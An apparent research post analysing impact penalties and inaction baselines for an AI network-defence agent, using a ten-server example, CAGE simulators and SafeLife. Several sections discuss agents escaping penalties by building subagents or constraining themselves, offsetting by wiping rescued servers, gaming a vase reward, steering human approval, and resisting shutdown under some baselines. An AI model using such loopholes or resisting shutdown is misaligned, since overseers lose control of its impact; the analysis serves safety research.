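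| Rescue requires a detour | 0.035 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

In the first layout, an agent with only the task reward nearly always freed the human, but only because the vat was in its way. The decrease-only penalty almost eliminated these accidental rescues. Smashing a vat is an irreversible loss, and with the penalty alone, the agent gets no reward for freeing the human. The penalty could also discourage other defences that have to destroy something, such as wiping an infected server to save the others.

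The empathy term restored almost all the rescues, and the penalty still protected vats where nobody was trapped. In the simplest layout without a human, agents with both terms left 99% of vats standing, while agents with only the empathy term left under 1%. Most results barely changed when the researchers varied the weights between 1 and 20, though at a weight of 1 the penalty could be too weak to stop agents from smashing vats for a shortcut.

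None of these layouts tests a harm already under way. The human doesn't move, and the grid has no rising water or time limit for the rescue, so after a no-op the human is just as trapped as before. A test of defence would need a layout in which the human drowns unless the agent acts. The penalty for breaking the vat would probably stay much the same, because the vat would survive a no-op. The empathy reward should grow, because a no-op would now leave the human worse off. Unlike an absolute penalty, a term that keeps its sign can reward the agent for preventing a bad default outcome.

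The grids also contain at most one other agent, and that agent always deserves help. An intruder on a server is another agent too. If the empathy term included him, the defender would lose reward for evicting him, because eviction reduces what he can do.

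## When does the agent still defend, and can an attacker make it stand by?

An impact penalty doesn't forbid defence. The agent defends whenever the reward for defending exceeds the weighted penalty:

$$\text{reward for defending} > \lambda \cdot \text{penalty for defending}.$$

If the task reward doesn't cover the attack, the left side is zero, so with an absolute penalty, any positive weight makes the agent stand by.

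### The vase on the belt

The closest published test of this condition is the conveyor-belt vase environment of Krakovna and colleagues. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt and loses none for moving, and an episode lasts 20 steps. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, with no random exploration in the last 1,000. Under all eight penalties that used the stepwise inaction baseline, the agents took the vase off and left it off. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 out of 1, so the reward alone was enough to produce the rescue, and the penalties didn't prevent it.

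This is weak evidence about defence because the researchers kept the best of eight weights for each penalty (0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300). A success means only that at least one weight allowed the rescue. For relative reachability, six of the eight should have allowed it regardless of the details of the grid. The deviation never exceeds 1, and the agent receives the penalty at the same step as the reward, so at a weight of 30 the rescue still earns at least $50 - 30 = 20$ points, minus any small penalties for walking to the belt. Only weights of 100 and 300 could have stopped the agent, and only if the deviation was above 0.5 or 0.17 respectively.

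They also tuned the weight separately for each environment. In their Box environment, the agent loses a point for every move and can take a shorter path by pushing a box into a corner, where it stays permanently. The weight has to be high enough to make the longer path worthwhile. The results don't show whether one weight could both protect the box and allow the rescue of the vase.

The designers also knew about the belt and made the rescue the rewarded task, whereas the designer of a security agent can't list every attack in advance. In the similar AUP experiment, where an agent saved a vase at the default weight of 0.67, the rescue again earned the reward. Unlike a conveyor belt, an attacker might also adapt to the agent's penalty.

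### A threshold for the ten servers

Suppose the agent in the ten-server example earns a task reward of $w$ for each server it saves, and an attacker tries to take $m$ servers in one step. The penalty is absolute, with no rollout. The thresholds below are derived from the formulas, not from experiments.

Without SCALE, the agent earns $wm$ by defending and loses $\lambda m$ to the penalty. The number of servers, $m$, cancels, so the agent defends when $w > \lambda$, whatever the size of the attack.

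With SCALE, which makes the penalty for a rescue grow faster than the harm averted, the condition becomes

$$wm > \lambda\,\frac{m}{10-m}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad 10-m > \frac{\lambda}{w}.$$

The left side of the second inequality is the number of servers that would survive a no-op. The agent therefore defends only if enough servers would survive without its help. At $\lambda = 3$ and $w = 1$, it stops an attack on six servers, where the reward is 6 and the weighted penalty is 4.5, but not an attack on eight, where the reward is 8 and the weighted penalty is 12.

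The table compares the reward with the weighted penalty at these values. The last column uses the absolute version of relative reachability, with states that record only which servers are intact.

| Servers attacked ($m$) | Reward | Penalty without SCALE | Penalty with SCALE | Penalty with relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 1.29 | 2.63 |
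| 6 | 6 | 18 | 4.50 | 2.95 |
| 7 | 7 | 21 | 7.00 | 2.98 |
| 8 | 8 | 24 | 12.00 | 2.99 |
| 9 | 9 | 27 | 27.00 | 2.99 |

At AUP's default weight of 0.67 and $w = 1$, the agent stops every attack that would leave at least one server. If $w$ is 0.2, it stops an attack on six servers but not an attack on seven.

Rewarding the agent for each server saved also has a drawback. At $\lambda = 0.67$ and $w = 1$, without SCALE, the agent earns a net 0.33 each time it blocks a one-server attack, but only once if it evicts the attacker. It therefore does best by keeping the attacker around, even though the penalty alone favours eviction.

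The company could avoid this by giving the agent a reward of $w$ once, at the end, for each server still intact. If the attacker takes one server per step, evicting him at the start then earns the agent $10w$ more than never defending. The weighted penalty for the eviction is $\lambda$ without a rollout and $10\lambda$ with a rollout horizon of nine, so the rollout raises the reward per server needed to make the agent defend from $\lambda/10$ to $\lambda$.

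### A narrow range of weights

A designer could make defence more likely by raising $w$ or lowering $\lambda$, but either change also makes the agent more willing to cause damage while defending. Suppose the agent can choose between a careful defence and a faster one that saves one more server but ruins a machine in another department. The penalty, again without SCALE, counts that machine the same as a server. The faster defence therefore adds $w$ to the reward and $2\lambda$ to the weighted penalty, with $\lambda$ for the extra server saved and $\lambda$ for the machine ruined.

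The agent defends only if $\lambda < w$, and it chooses the careful defence only if $\lambda > w/2$. At $w = 0.8$, a careful defence therefore needs a weight between 0.4 and 0.8. The grid of weights from the vase experiment would miss this range. The agent ruins the machine at a weight of 0.3 and stands by at 1. With a decrease-only penalty, any weight above 0.8 would produce a careful defence, because the agent would incur no penalty for saving servers.

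Lindner and colleagues warn about this kind of tuning in general. Designers often start with a high weight and reduce it until the agent behaves as they want. If they reduce it in fixed steps, they may jump straight from an agent that does nothing to one that behaves unsafely. Lindner and colleagues also expect agents that predict the consequences of their actions in great detail to have a stronger incentive to do nothing. In an environment where small changes have large effects, such an agent predicts large differences from the baseline after almost any action.

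Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty weight $\lambda$ can express how strongly the designer suspects that the reward is misspecified. A designer with serious doubts about a security agent's reward would then choose a high $\lambda$, which also makes the agent more likely to stand by during an attack.

### How an attacker can use the threshold

With SCALE, an attacker who knows the ratio $\lambda/w$ knows how many servers he must attack to make the agent stand by. At a ratio of 3, an attacker who tries to take six of the ten servers gets none, but one who tries to take eight gets all eight. He can then take one of the remaining two, because saving it would earn the agent 1 point but incur a weighted penalty of 3.

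An attacker who can't take that many servers at once could wait until fewer are running. With $k$ servers running, the agent defends if $k - m > \lambda/w$. It would normally stop an attack on five servers, because the reward is 5 and the weighted penalty is 3. If three servers are down for maintenance and $V$ leaves them out, the weighted penalty for stopping the same attack is 7.5, so the agent stands by.

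A bluff may also work, because the agent has to predict what would happen after a no-op. Suppose the attacker can take two servers in a step but plants evidence that leads the agent to expect the loss of nine. The agent predicts a reward of 9 and a weighted penalty of 27 for stopping him, so it does nothing and the company loses two servers. With an accurate forecast, the agent would have defended, for a reward of 2 and a weighted penalty of 0.75.

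With relative reachability, the attacker does better with a small attack. The agent in the table ignores an attack on one or two servers but stops an attack on three or more, because the penalty levels off while the reward keeps growing. The attacker gets two servers at most. Once one server is gone, half of the states are unreachable whatever the agent does, so the weighted penalty for saving the next server falls from 1.5 to 0.75 and the agent starts to defend.

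Without SCALE, whether the agent defends depends only on $w$ and $\lambda$, so the attacker gains nothing by changing the size of his attack. At $w = 1$ and $\lambda = 3$, the agent never defends, so he has no need to change it.

### When low impact outranks the task

Some designers don't want the task reward to outweigh the impact penalty at all. Nayebi's proposal for corrigible agents ranks five goals: deferring to a human, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing the task. For the ranking to hold when the task utility lies between $-B$ and $B$, the weights $\alpha_4$ for low impact and $\alpha_5$ for the task must satisfy

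$$\alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5,$$

where $|c_{\min}|$ is the smallest penalty above zero that the agent can incur.

The effect on defence depends on the baseline, which Nayebi changed between versions of the paper. In the first version, from July 2025, he used an unchanged world as the reference, so the agent incurs no penalty for a successful block but does incur one for letting the attacker take a server. The low-impact goal itself therefore requires defence. Nayebi revised the paper in November 2025, and the version in the February 2026 workshop proceedings explicitly uses the stepwise inaction baseline, so the reference now includes the attacker's next step.

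With the newer definition, the agent never defends the servers. If the only auxiliary utility is the fraction of intact servers, the smallest penalty above zero is 0.1. With $B = 1$, $\alpha_4$ must then be more than $20\alpha_5$. Saving one server adds a penalty of $0.1\alpha_4$, which is more than $2\alpha_5$, but improves the task utility by at most $2\alpha_5$. The agent therefore stands by even if the company values the server as highly as the scale allows.

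Human approval doesn't solve this. Nayebi's agent asks a human before it acts, but the paper counts every step with a penalty above zero as a safety failure, even if the human approved the action. Doing nothing incurs no penalty, so the agent will propose that if it is free to.

In the simplest version of the game, the agent has a single action to propose and chooses only what to tell the human about it. Suppose the action is to block the attack. If the human refuses, the agent switches off and the attack goes ahead as in the baseline, so the penalty is zero. The highest-ranked message is therefore the truthful one most likely to make the human refuse.

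The newer definition also applies to the off-switch. The second goal penalises any difference from the no-op baseline in whether the switch works. If a saboteur is about to break the switch, the switch is broken in the baseline, so an agent that protects it incurs the maximum penalty of 1. Nayebi also suggests an auxiliary utility that equals 1 as long as the agent's own values stay unchanged. If an intruder is about to overwrite them, the agent incurs a penalty for stopping him. This is a poor result because, as the same paper proves, no program can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever misbehave, which makes a hacked agent hard to deal with afterwards.

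Nayebi offers a softer version for cases where $|c_{\min}|$ is very small, which counts only the part of the penalty above a margin $\tau$. With $\tau = 0.3$, the agent could save up to three servers per step without penalty, so the task reward could again be enough to make it defend. An attacker who knew the margin would take four servers at once. The margin would also let the agent destroy up to three servers per step without penalty.

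### Defence installed in advance

An agent that would stand by during an attack may still prepare for one. Suppose an attacker will arrive in $d$ steps and then take one server per step. The agent can install an automatic firewall that permanently keeps the attacker out.

Without a rollout, the agent incurs no penalty for installing the firewall before the attacker arrives, because all ten servers are intact right afterwards with or without it. When the attacker arrives, the firewall stops him even if the agent does nothing, so its blocks are part of the default. At $\lambda = 3$ and $w = 1$, without SCALE, the agent won't block even one step of an attack, but it can protect all ten servers without penalty by installing the firewall one step before the attack.

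With a rollout, the agent incurs a penalty for every loss that the firewall prevents within the horizon. For an end-point comparison, the penalty is

$$\min\big(\max(0,\; h+1-d),\; 10\big).$$

At a horizon of nine, the penalty is 10 if the attack is already under way, 5 if it is five steps away, and 0 if it is ten or more steps away. With discounted rollouts, the penalty is $\gamma^d$ times the penalty for evicting the attacker, where $d$ is the number of steps until the attack. At $\gamma = 0.9$, it falls from 6.5 for an attack under way to 0.8 for one 20 steps away. In both versions, the agent does best to install the firewall early if it can predict the attack, so an attacker has good reason to give no warning.

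The attacker also has reason to disable the firewall first. While the firewall works, a no-op is safe, and a rollout would penalise the agent for removing the firewall. Once the attacker has disabled it, a no-op leads to losses again, and restoring the firewall during the attack incurs the same penalty as an eviction.

The end-point comparison also rewards the agent for a deliberate delay. Take an attack already under way, a horizon of four, and the same $\lambda = 3$ and $w = 1$. A firewall that starts immediately saves all ten servers, for a reward of 10, but its weighted penalty is 15, so the agent won't install it. Now suppose the agent can set a timer that starts the firewall after five steps. The company loses five servers first, the two rollouts end in the same state, and the penalty is zero. The firewall then saves the other five servers, for a reward of 5. The agent therefore chooses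 the delayed firewall, even though it loses half of the servers. Discounted rollouts remove most of this advantage, because they also count what happens after the fifth step. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the delayed firewall has an unweighted penalty of 2.4.

### Subagents

A firewall is a simple example of a subagent, a second machine or program that an agent builds and leaves to act by itself. The stepwise baseline doesn't penalise a no-op, so an agent that builds a subagent and then does nothing can be penalised only for building it, whatever the subagent does afterwards. Stuart Armstrong studied this loophole in a 2020 forum post, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*.

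In Armstrong's gridworld, a robot earns its reward when any robot reaches a blue button. The penalty depends on how quickly the first robot could reach a red button. The first robot assembles a second from nearby parts, which doesn't change its own distance from the red button. It programs the second robot to wait two turns and then act without restriction, and it attaches the legs last. The first robot incurs no penalty for this construction.

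An earlier post in the series, *Appendix*, shows how much power an agent can gain this way without being penalised. A robot walks down a corridor lined with devices that would give it the permanent ability to teleport. The penalty discourages it from approaching them, so it zigzags to keep its distance. If it can build a subagent, it builds one and stops moving, and the subagent goes straight to a teleporter. One commenter called this the main open challenge in impact measurement.

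Armstrong found that inaction rollouts restrict the subagent trick. The subagent would need to behave well in the predicted future and do as it likes in the real one, but it can't tell them apart because the agent does nothing in both. In *(In)action rollouts*, he had suggested that the agent could get around this by taking an action with a tiny penalty to signal that the prediction no longer applies. A commenter objected that building the subagent would still incur a penalty if the subagent achieved any of the auxiliary goals.

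That objection holds for the firewall. Its purpose is to keep servers intact, and $V$ counts intact servers, so a long enough rollout includes every server the firewall saves. A subagent designed to leave the auxiliary values unchanged could avoid the penalty, so the penalty is more likely to discourage an ordinary firewall than such a subagent.

Armstrong doubts that counting the subagent's options as well as the agent's can fix the penalty, because the designer would first have to define what a subagent is. He compares a robot programmed to roll straight past the red button with a boulder rolling along the same path. Neither can turn aside, so it isn't clear why the penalty should treat only one of them as having a choice.

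A commenter under the main post considered removing the no-op from the formula. The agent would then have a reason to stop people from getting better at the auxiliary goals, because the penalty doesn't distinguish people from subagents. The commenter thought a robust measure would need some account of responsibility, and gave the example of a couple whose son breaks a vase. Whether the parents are to blame depends partly on his age. Another commenter replied that responsibility is a red herring in impact measurement.

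Armstrong also points out that the agent can use the loophole without a second machine, by restricting its own future actions. This reduces the penalty, which depends on what the agent could do in the future. A robot that makes itself unable to turn, for example, can walk past the red button without a penalty for getting closer to it. Armstrong calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would give up some reward now to limit its later choices.

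The firewall shows a similar pattern. At $\lambda = 3$ and $w = 1$, without SCALE or rollouts, the agent won't give up 3 points to save one server during an attack. If the company also rewards the agent for servers that the firewall saves, then one step earlier it would give up almost 10 points for a firewall that saves all ten. It would do so because it can't rely on itself to defend the servers later.

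Whether this is a true inconsistency depends on what the agent's model covers. If the model includes the firewall, the penalised reward depends only on the current state and action, so a plan that is best before the attack remains best during it. However, the penalty for protecting the same ten servers still depends on when the agent acts.

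## How far apart are defending and doing nothing in simulated network attacks?

The ten servers and the speed at which the attacker takes them are fictional. Cyber-defence simulators offer more realistic figures. Researchers use them to train agents that protect a modelled network, and often publish the score of an agent that does nothing alongside the scores of trained defenders. No published network defender appears to have trained with an impact penalty, so the gap between the do-nothing score and a trained defender's score is only a proxy for the penalty.

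### The CAGE 2 network

CAGE Challenge 2 was a public competition for automated network defenders. Its network has three parts: user machines, more important enterprise servers, and a subnet with a critical operational server. At each turn, the attacker can scan for machines, break into one, gain administrator rights on it, or disrupt the operational server's service. The defender can do nothing, look for signs of intrusion, remove malicious programs, restore a machine to a clean state, or install a decoy.

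The attack is already under way when the defender first acts. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) explains that the attacker starts every episode with full control of one user machine. A no-op on the first turn therefore lets the attack continue.

Sandoval, Mavroudis and colleagues (2025), in *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence*, list what the defender loses per turn:

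| Event | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Attacker holds a user machine | 0.1 |
| Attacker holds a server | 1 |
| Attacker disrupts the operational server | 10 |
| Defender restores a machine | 1 |

The score starts at 0 and can only fall. The organisers supplied three attackers. B-line knows the network and heads straight for the operational server, Meander has to explore and takes over one subnet at a time, and Sleep never attacks. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) examines the defenders that came first and third. Both did nothing on nearly every turn against Sleep, scoring 0, but never chose to do nothing against the other two attackers.

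### Restoring the operational server

Suppose the attacker is disrupting the operational server, which lowers the simulator's score by 11 points per turn (1 for holding the server and 10 for the disruption). The only auxiliary value, $V$, is the running total of that score. We compare the end points of two inaction rollouts, one starting with a restore and the other with a no-op.

The restore costs 1 point and saves 11 per turn until the attacker returns. If he returns after $r$ turns and the agent stays idle, both rollouts lose 11 points per turn from then on. The gap therefore stops growing at about

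$$11r - 1.$$

That is 21 points if he needs two turns and 54 if he needs five. A lasting eviction would save $11T - 1$ points over a rollout of $T$ turns, or 1,099 over 100 turns. Because the damage recurs every turn, the penalty for such an eviction keeps rising as the rollout gets longer, whereas in the ten-server example it stopped at 10 because the attacker ran out of servers to take.

In CAGE 2, the defender can't evict the attacker for good, because it can never clean the machine through which the attacker entered. A restore therefore falls between a block and an eviction, and $r$ may be small. Claypoole and colleagues report that in the second half of most episodes, the attacker repeatedly breaks into a machine and the defender immediately restores it.

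Without a rollout, the penalty would be about 11 for any value of $r$, because AUP's Q-function for the no-op lets the agent restore the server one turn later.

With this auxiliary value, dividing by SCALE would turn the penalty into a bonus, because the score is never positive and SCALE would therefore be negative. The designer could instead divide by the penalty for a mild action, such as restoring a healthy machine, which changes the score by 1 point. The scaled penalty for restoring the operational server would then be $11r - 1$.

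### How the gap grows over an episode

*Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the organisers' reference scores for episodes of 30, 50 and 100 turns. The trained defender in the table uses PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The last column is the trained defender's score minus the do-nothing score.

| Attacker | Turns | Do nothing | Restore only | Trained defender | Gap |
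|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | 30 | −218.65 | −58.33 | −8.75 | 209.90 |
| B-line | 50 | −480.17 | −93.05 | −14.92 | 465.25 |
| B-line | 100 | −1,134.03 | −184.34 | −30.19 | 1,103.84 |
| Meander | 30 | −39.31 | −44.29 | −7.31 | 32.00 |
| Meander | 50 | −267.60 | −85.75 | −12.04 | 255.56 |
| Meander | 100 | −972.43 | −192.63 | −22.21 | 950.22 |

Against B-line, the gap grows by 12.8 points per turn, both between 30 and 50 turns and between 50 and 100. The idle defender loses 13.1 points per turn in both intervals, which fits a loss of 11 for the operational server and about 2 for other machines. The trained defender loses 0.3. If we extend the line backwards, the gap reaches zero at about turn 14, so B-line probably needs about that long to do serious damage.

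Meander takes longer to reach the operational server. The gap between defending against it and doing nothing is only 32 points after 30 turns but 30 times as large after 100. In the 30-turn episodes, a defender that only restores machines does slightly worse than one that does nothing, probably because it loses points for restores before the attacker has reached any machine whose compromise would lose it many points. By 50 turns it does far better.

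A better defender barely changes the gap, because nearly all of it comes from the damage that the attacker does to an idle defender. The best entry from Wolk and colleagues combined several trained agents and came second in the competition. It lost only 11.5 points to B-line over 100 turns, compared with 30.19 for the reference agent, but this widens the gap by less than 2%. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that when the winner of the first CAGE challenge defended the network, the operational server was on average never compromised, so most of the damage occurred only when the defender did nothing.

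### From a score gap to a penalty

An agent that does nothing for a whole episode corresponds to the initial inaction baseline, not the stepwise one. The two baselines are related if every inaction rollout runs to the end of the episode.

Let $G_t$ be the expected final score if the agent defends for $t$ turns and then does nothing. $G_0$ is then the do-nothing score, and $G_T$ is the score of an agent that defends for all $T$ turns. With the score as the only auxiliary value, the expected penalty for turn $t$ is at least $|G_t - G_{t-1}|$. The changes in $G_t$ add up to the whole gap, so the penalties must add up to at least as much:

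$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} |G_t - G_{t-1}| \;\ge\; |G_T - G_0|.$$

The reference agent's unscaled penalties over 100 turns against B-line would therefore total at least 1,104 points. The total would be higher if some of its actions made things worse, because an absolute penalty adds harm done to harm averted.

The agent may still defend despite this gap. If the same score also serves as its task reward and every action helps, defending adds 1,104 points of reward and incurs a penalty of $\lambda$ times 1,104. The agent therefore defends whenever $\lambda$ is below 1, however severe the attack. At AUP's default weight of 0.67, it would keep about 364 points of the gain. A large gap deters defence only when the task reward gives the network less weight than the auxiliary value does.

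### What a CAGE 4 score includes

In CAGE Challenge 4, a team of agents defends a network over episodes of 500 turns. The reward counts work that simulated users lose, services they can't reach and disruptions the attacker completes. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) audited the simulator and two published defenders, KEEP and H-MARL, in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*. Doing nothing scores −6,592.68, KEEP scores −191.34 and H-MARL scores −131.34, so the two defenders beat doing nothing by about 6,401 and 6,461 points. KEEP's gap averages 12.8 points per turn, the same as B-line's in CAGE 2, but this is a coincidence because the two rewards count different things.

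Random variation is too small to obscure the gap between a defender and an idle agent. Rice and colleagues estimate a standard error of 6.3 points for KEEP's average over 100 episodes, and identical copies of KEEP differed by up to 14.9 points on the same set of starting conditions. This variation does make good defenders hard to rank, since the top two entries on the leaderboard are only 4.65 points apart.

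The score also includes penalties that have little to do with the attack. Every restore subtracts 1 point, a penalty that the reward tables in the challenge's documentation omit. This penalty makes up 41.4% of KEEP's loss and 40.3 points of the 50.9-point gap between KEEP and H-MARL on the same 100 episodes.

The CAGE 4 simulator sometimes deducts a point for a restore that never happens. A restore takes five turns, and if a defender orders another action from an agent that is still busy, the simulator drops the order without an error message, but still deducts a point if the order was a restore. H-MARL normally checks whether its agents are busy. When Rice and colleagues switched this check off, H-MARL's score fell by 145.98 points per episode, although its agents carried out the same actions in all 100 episodes. An impact penalty based on the state of the network would be the same with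 or without the check.

The score gap could also be smaller than the total of the stepwise penalties. Only 45.6% of KEEP's restores hit a machine that the attacker held just before the restore finished. A needless restore interrupts a machine that would have kept running after a no-op, so a stepwise penalty could count it as a deviation. The score instead subtracts the harm of needless restores from the benefit of successful ones.

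### How simulators charge for disruption

The CAGE designers also wanted to discourage unnecessary disruption, but they chose a flat penalty of 1 point for a restore, whether the machine is healthy or under attack. In the example above, the penalty for restoring the operational server for five turns would still be 1 point under CAGE 2's rules, compared with 54 under an unscaled impact penalty with a long enough rollout. The flat penalty doesn't increase when an attack is more serious and defending averts more harm.

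It doesn't guarantee careful defence either. Claypoole and colleagues found that 65–70% of the top defenders' restores in CAGE 2 were of machines on which the attacker had only ordinary user access. Removing the attacker's programs would have worked just as well on those machines, without a penalty.

Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, also worry that a defender may protect the network at the expense of its users. They work with a modified CAGE 2 in which the trained defender gets no reward for protecting three types of critical server. Instead of retraining it, they mix its policy $\pi_{\text{RL}}$ with a second policy that favours protecting those servers:

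$$\pi = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{RL}} + \alpha\,\pi_{\text{align}}.$$

The weight $\alpha$ can change during an attack. An agent earns credit for damage it prevents or repairs, which measures how well it protects the critical servers. An absolute impact penalty would subtract much the same quantity.

Other designers penalise inaction. Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, used the Cyberwheel simulator, where the defender's main tool is a decoy machine. In the original reward, doing nothing carries no penalty and placing a decoy loses 20 points. The researchers asked a language model to design rewards that would make the defender more proactive. In both resulting designs, doing nothing incurs an immediate penalty of 5 points and a recurring penalty of 1, and in one of them placing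 a decoy gains 20. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, by contrast, a no-op never incurs a penalty.

A designer can also forbid certain actions outright. *Shielded Analysis* (Hsain and Almuhammadi, 2026) uses a table of the actions that keep a chosen safety rule intact against every attack the model allows. A safe defence existed in all five configurations tested. But two network layouts with nearly identical formal safety profiles averaged 22.7% and 80.7% clean machines under attack. I would therefore be wary of assuming that the gap between defending and doing nothing in one simulated network holds in another.

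### Penalised agents in SafeLife

The closest large experiments with a real impact penalty are in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), where Turner and colleagues tested AUP in a game with no network or attacker. The game, SafeLife, is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. This was the largest early test of AUP, since SafeLife has billions of states and the earlier grids had dozens. The agent earns rewards for creating or removing certain cells, and the researchers count damage to green patterns as the side effect.

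The agents learned a single auxiliary reward from 100,000 steps of random exploration, then learned its Q-function over a million steps. The penalty used neither an inaction rollout nor SCALE.

Three of the four tasks are static, so nothing changes until the agent interferes. Only the fourth, append-spawn, changes by itself, because devices called spawners keep producing yellow cells at random. In that task, AUP agents earned 111% as much reward as ordinary PPO agents and caused 39% as many side effects.

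This result is encouraging for AUP in a changing world, but it doesn't show how AUP would treat an agent that had to stop the spawners. They aren't an attack, the agent gets no reward for stopping them, and the side-effect score ignores yellow cells. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) reports that agents penalised for departing from the starting state destroyed newly spawned yellow patterns to bring the world closer to that state, which is the same interference as taking the sushi off the belt.

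In one of the static tasks, AUP agents with a final weight of 0.1 earned an average reward of 30.9, close to the 31.4 of agents without a penalty. The reward fell to 12.1 at a weight of 0.5, 3.2 at 1, and zero at 5, where the agents had stopped moving. These motionless agents caused no side effects, but they would also have been unable to defend anything.

A similar experiment in CAGE would be harder because the defender sees only part of the network, and some of its alerts are false. Turner and colleagues noted in 2020 that nobody had tested AUP under such conditions. The auxiliary value needn't be a Q-function, since *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* allows any scoring function. In a simulator, researchers can also observe what an attacker would have done after a no-op. Rice and colleagues could reproduce a CAGE 4 run exactly by fixing the random seeds of both the simulator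 and the defender. A researcher could use the same method to run each action and its no-op from identical states and record the penalty directly.

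## Which other baselines or rollout policies would leave defence unpenalised?

Defence incurs a penalty because the baseline contains the attack, so a designer could look for a baseline that doesn't. The table gives the total penalty over ten steps of the ten-server attack for six candidates. The penalty is absolute, $V$ is the number of intact servers, and there is no inaction rollout.

| Baseline | Block for ten steps | Evict at the first step | Do nothing for ten steps |
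|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| Initial inaction | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Stepwise, with "block" as the default action | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| State just before the last action | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Stepwise inaction, attacker removed | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The starting-state baseline always compares the agent's state with ten running servers, so an agent that keeps all ten incurs no penalty. An idle agent loses one server per step, and its total penalty over ten steps is $1 + 2 + \dots + 10 = 55$. This baseline also penalises delay. An agent that idles for three steps and then evicts the attacker stays three servers short and incurs a total penalty of 27.

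However, this baseline gives the agent a reason to interfere with other people's changes. If a technician retires an old server at the first step, the agent incurs a penalty of 1 at each of the ten steps unless it stops him. The baseline also penalises the agent for repairing damage done before it was switched on. If the company installs the agent after the attacker has taken five servers, restoring them from backup puts the network five servers away from the baseline at every later step.

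With the initial inaction baseline, the figures for blocking and idling swap. The reference loses a server at every step, so the penalty for keeping all ten rises from 1 after the first step to 10 after the tenth, a total of 55. An eviction also incurs 55, compared with 1 under the stepwise baseline, because the penalty is applied at every step for as long as the difference lasts.

The initial inaction baseline does leave defence unpenalised if the agent let the attacker in. On AXRP, Krakovna said that burglars might come through the door her shopping agent leaves open. Suppose the security agent opens a port to fetch an update and the attacker enters through it. If the agent had done nothing since the start, the port would have stayed closed, so all ten servers survive in the baseline. The total penalty becomes 0 for blocking and 55 for idling. Under the stepwise baseline, the open port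 is part of the default one step later, so the totals stay at 10 for blocking and 0 for idling.

Replacing the no-op with a block keeps the stepwise form but changes the default action. A block now matches the default, and an idle agent ends each step one server below it, which adds up to 10. The change also affects what the agent does when its task reward doesn't cover the attack. Under the formal definition of interference, the default policy should be the best one when the agent receives only the impact term, which means idling through the attack if the default is a no-op and blocking it if the default is a block.

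However, the agent can then be penalised for a no-op, and it isn't penalised for any damage that the default would also do. If each block cuts off some customers for a step, the baseline cuts them off too, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to find a less disruptive block.

In the comments on Vika's baseline post, adamShimi suggested comparing the outcome with the current state (fifth row). Each lost server then counts once, so the total penalty is 10 instead of 55. Turner replied that he likes this baseline a lot, but that it gives the agent a strong reason to avoid shutdown. The agent is running now and could stay running, so letting someone switch it off is a large change. The technician's problem also remains, though the penalty for his retired server falls from 10 to 1.

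### Paid once for stopping the attack

The initial inaction baseline's total of 55 assumes that the agent keeps defending, but the agent may have good reason to stop. This assumption matters because Krakovna and her co-authors have recommended the baseline since 2020.

If the company rewards the agent only for blocking the first step of the attack, the agent gets the same reward whether or not it goes on blocking. Blocking every step incurs the full penalty of 55. If the agent instead lets the attacker through from the second step on, it always has one server more than the baseline, so it incurs 1 at each step and 10 in total. Letting the attack through therefore raises its return by $45\lambda$. An agent that can wipe servers can also offset its first block, like putting the rescued vase back on the belt. At the second step, it wipes the server it has just saved while the attacker takes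 another, which leaves eight servers in both the actual world and the baseline and reduces its total penalty to 1.

Krakovna prefers to keep the baseline and change the task reward. In the appendix to their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues suggest rewarding every state in which the task is complete, for instance with 1 point for each step at which the vase is intact. For the servers, let the reward be $w$ per intact server per step. Blocking the attack throughout preserves 45 more server-steps than letting it through after the first step, so it earns $45w$ more reward and incurs $45\lambda$ more penalty. The agent therefore keeps defending if $w > \lambda$.

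The agent's behaviour depends on how the reward is defined. If the company gives a reward of $w$ only for steps at which all ten servers are intact, the reward stays the same while the weighted penalty grows from $\lambda$ at the first step to $10\lambda$ at the tenth. An agent that can wipe servers will do so as soon as the penalty exceeds the reward. At $w = 6.5\lambda$, it defends for six steps and then destroys seven servers. It defends to the end only if $w > 10\lambda$.

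On AXRP, Krakovna described this as a division of labour in which the reward covers what to do and the impact measure covers what not to do. She also admitted that she had designed the vase reward badly. In the first version of the environment, agents repeatedly put the vase on the belt and took it off again to collect more reward. She fixed this with what she called a hack, making the vase impossible to catch once it was back on the belt.

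The interviewer, Daniel Filan, doubted that a designer could list everything good that follows from a finished task. If an AI system finds a cure for cancer, the benefit lies in what the patients do with their longer lives, and a reward function can hardly cover all that. Krakovna agreed that this was hard. A company has the same problem with its servers, because it values both the machines and the orders, payrolls and backups that depend on them.

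Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to the repaired reward. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough for the agent to ignore side effects while completing the task, such as ruining a machine in another department. Second, many tasks, such as guarding a network, have no completed state. Third, an agent that earns points for as long as the task stays complete has a reason to prevent its own shutdown. I think the third objection is the most serious for a security agent, since the initial inaction baseline with an absolute penalty was one of the few combinations under which the agent accepted shutdown in the Correction experiment.

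For designers who can't write such a reward, Vika proposed restarting the baseline's no-ops from the current state whenever the agent receives a task reward. This assumes that rewards are rare and that the designer hasn't added small rewards for progress.

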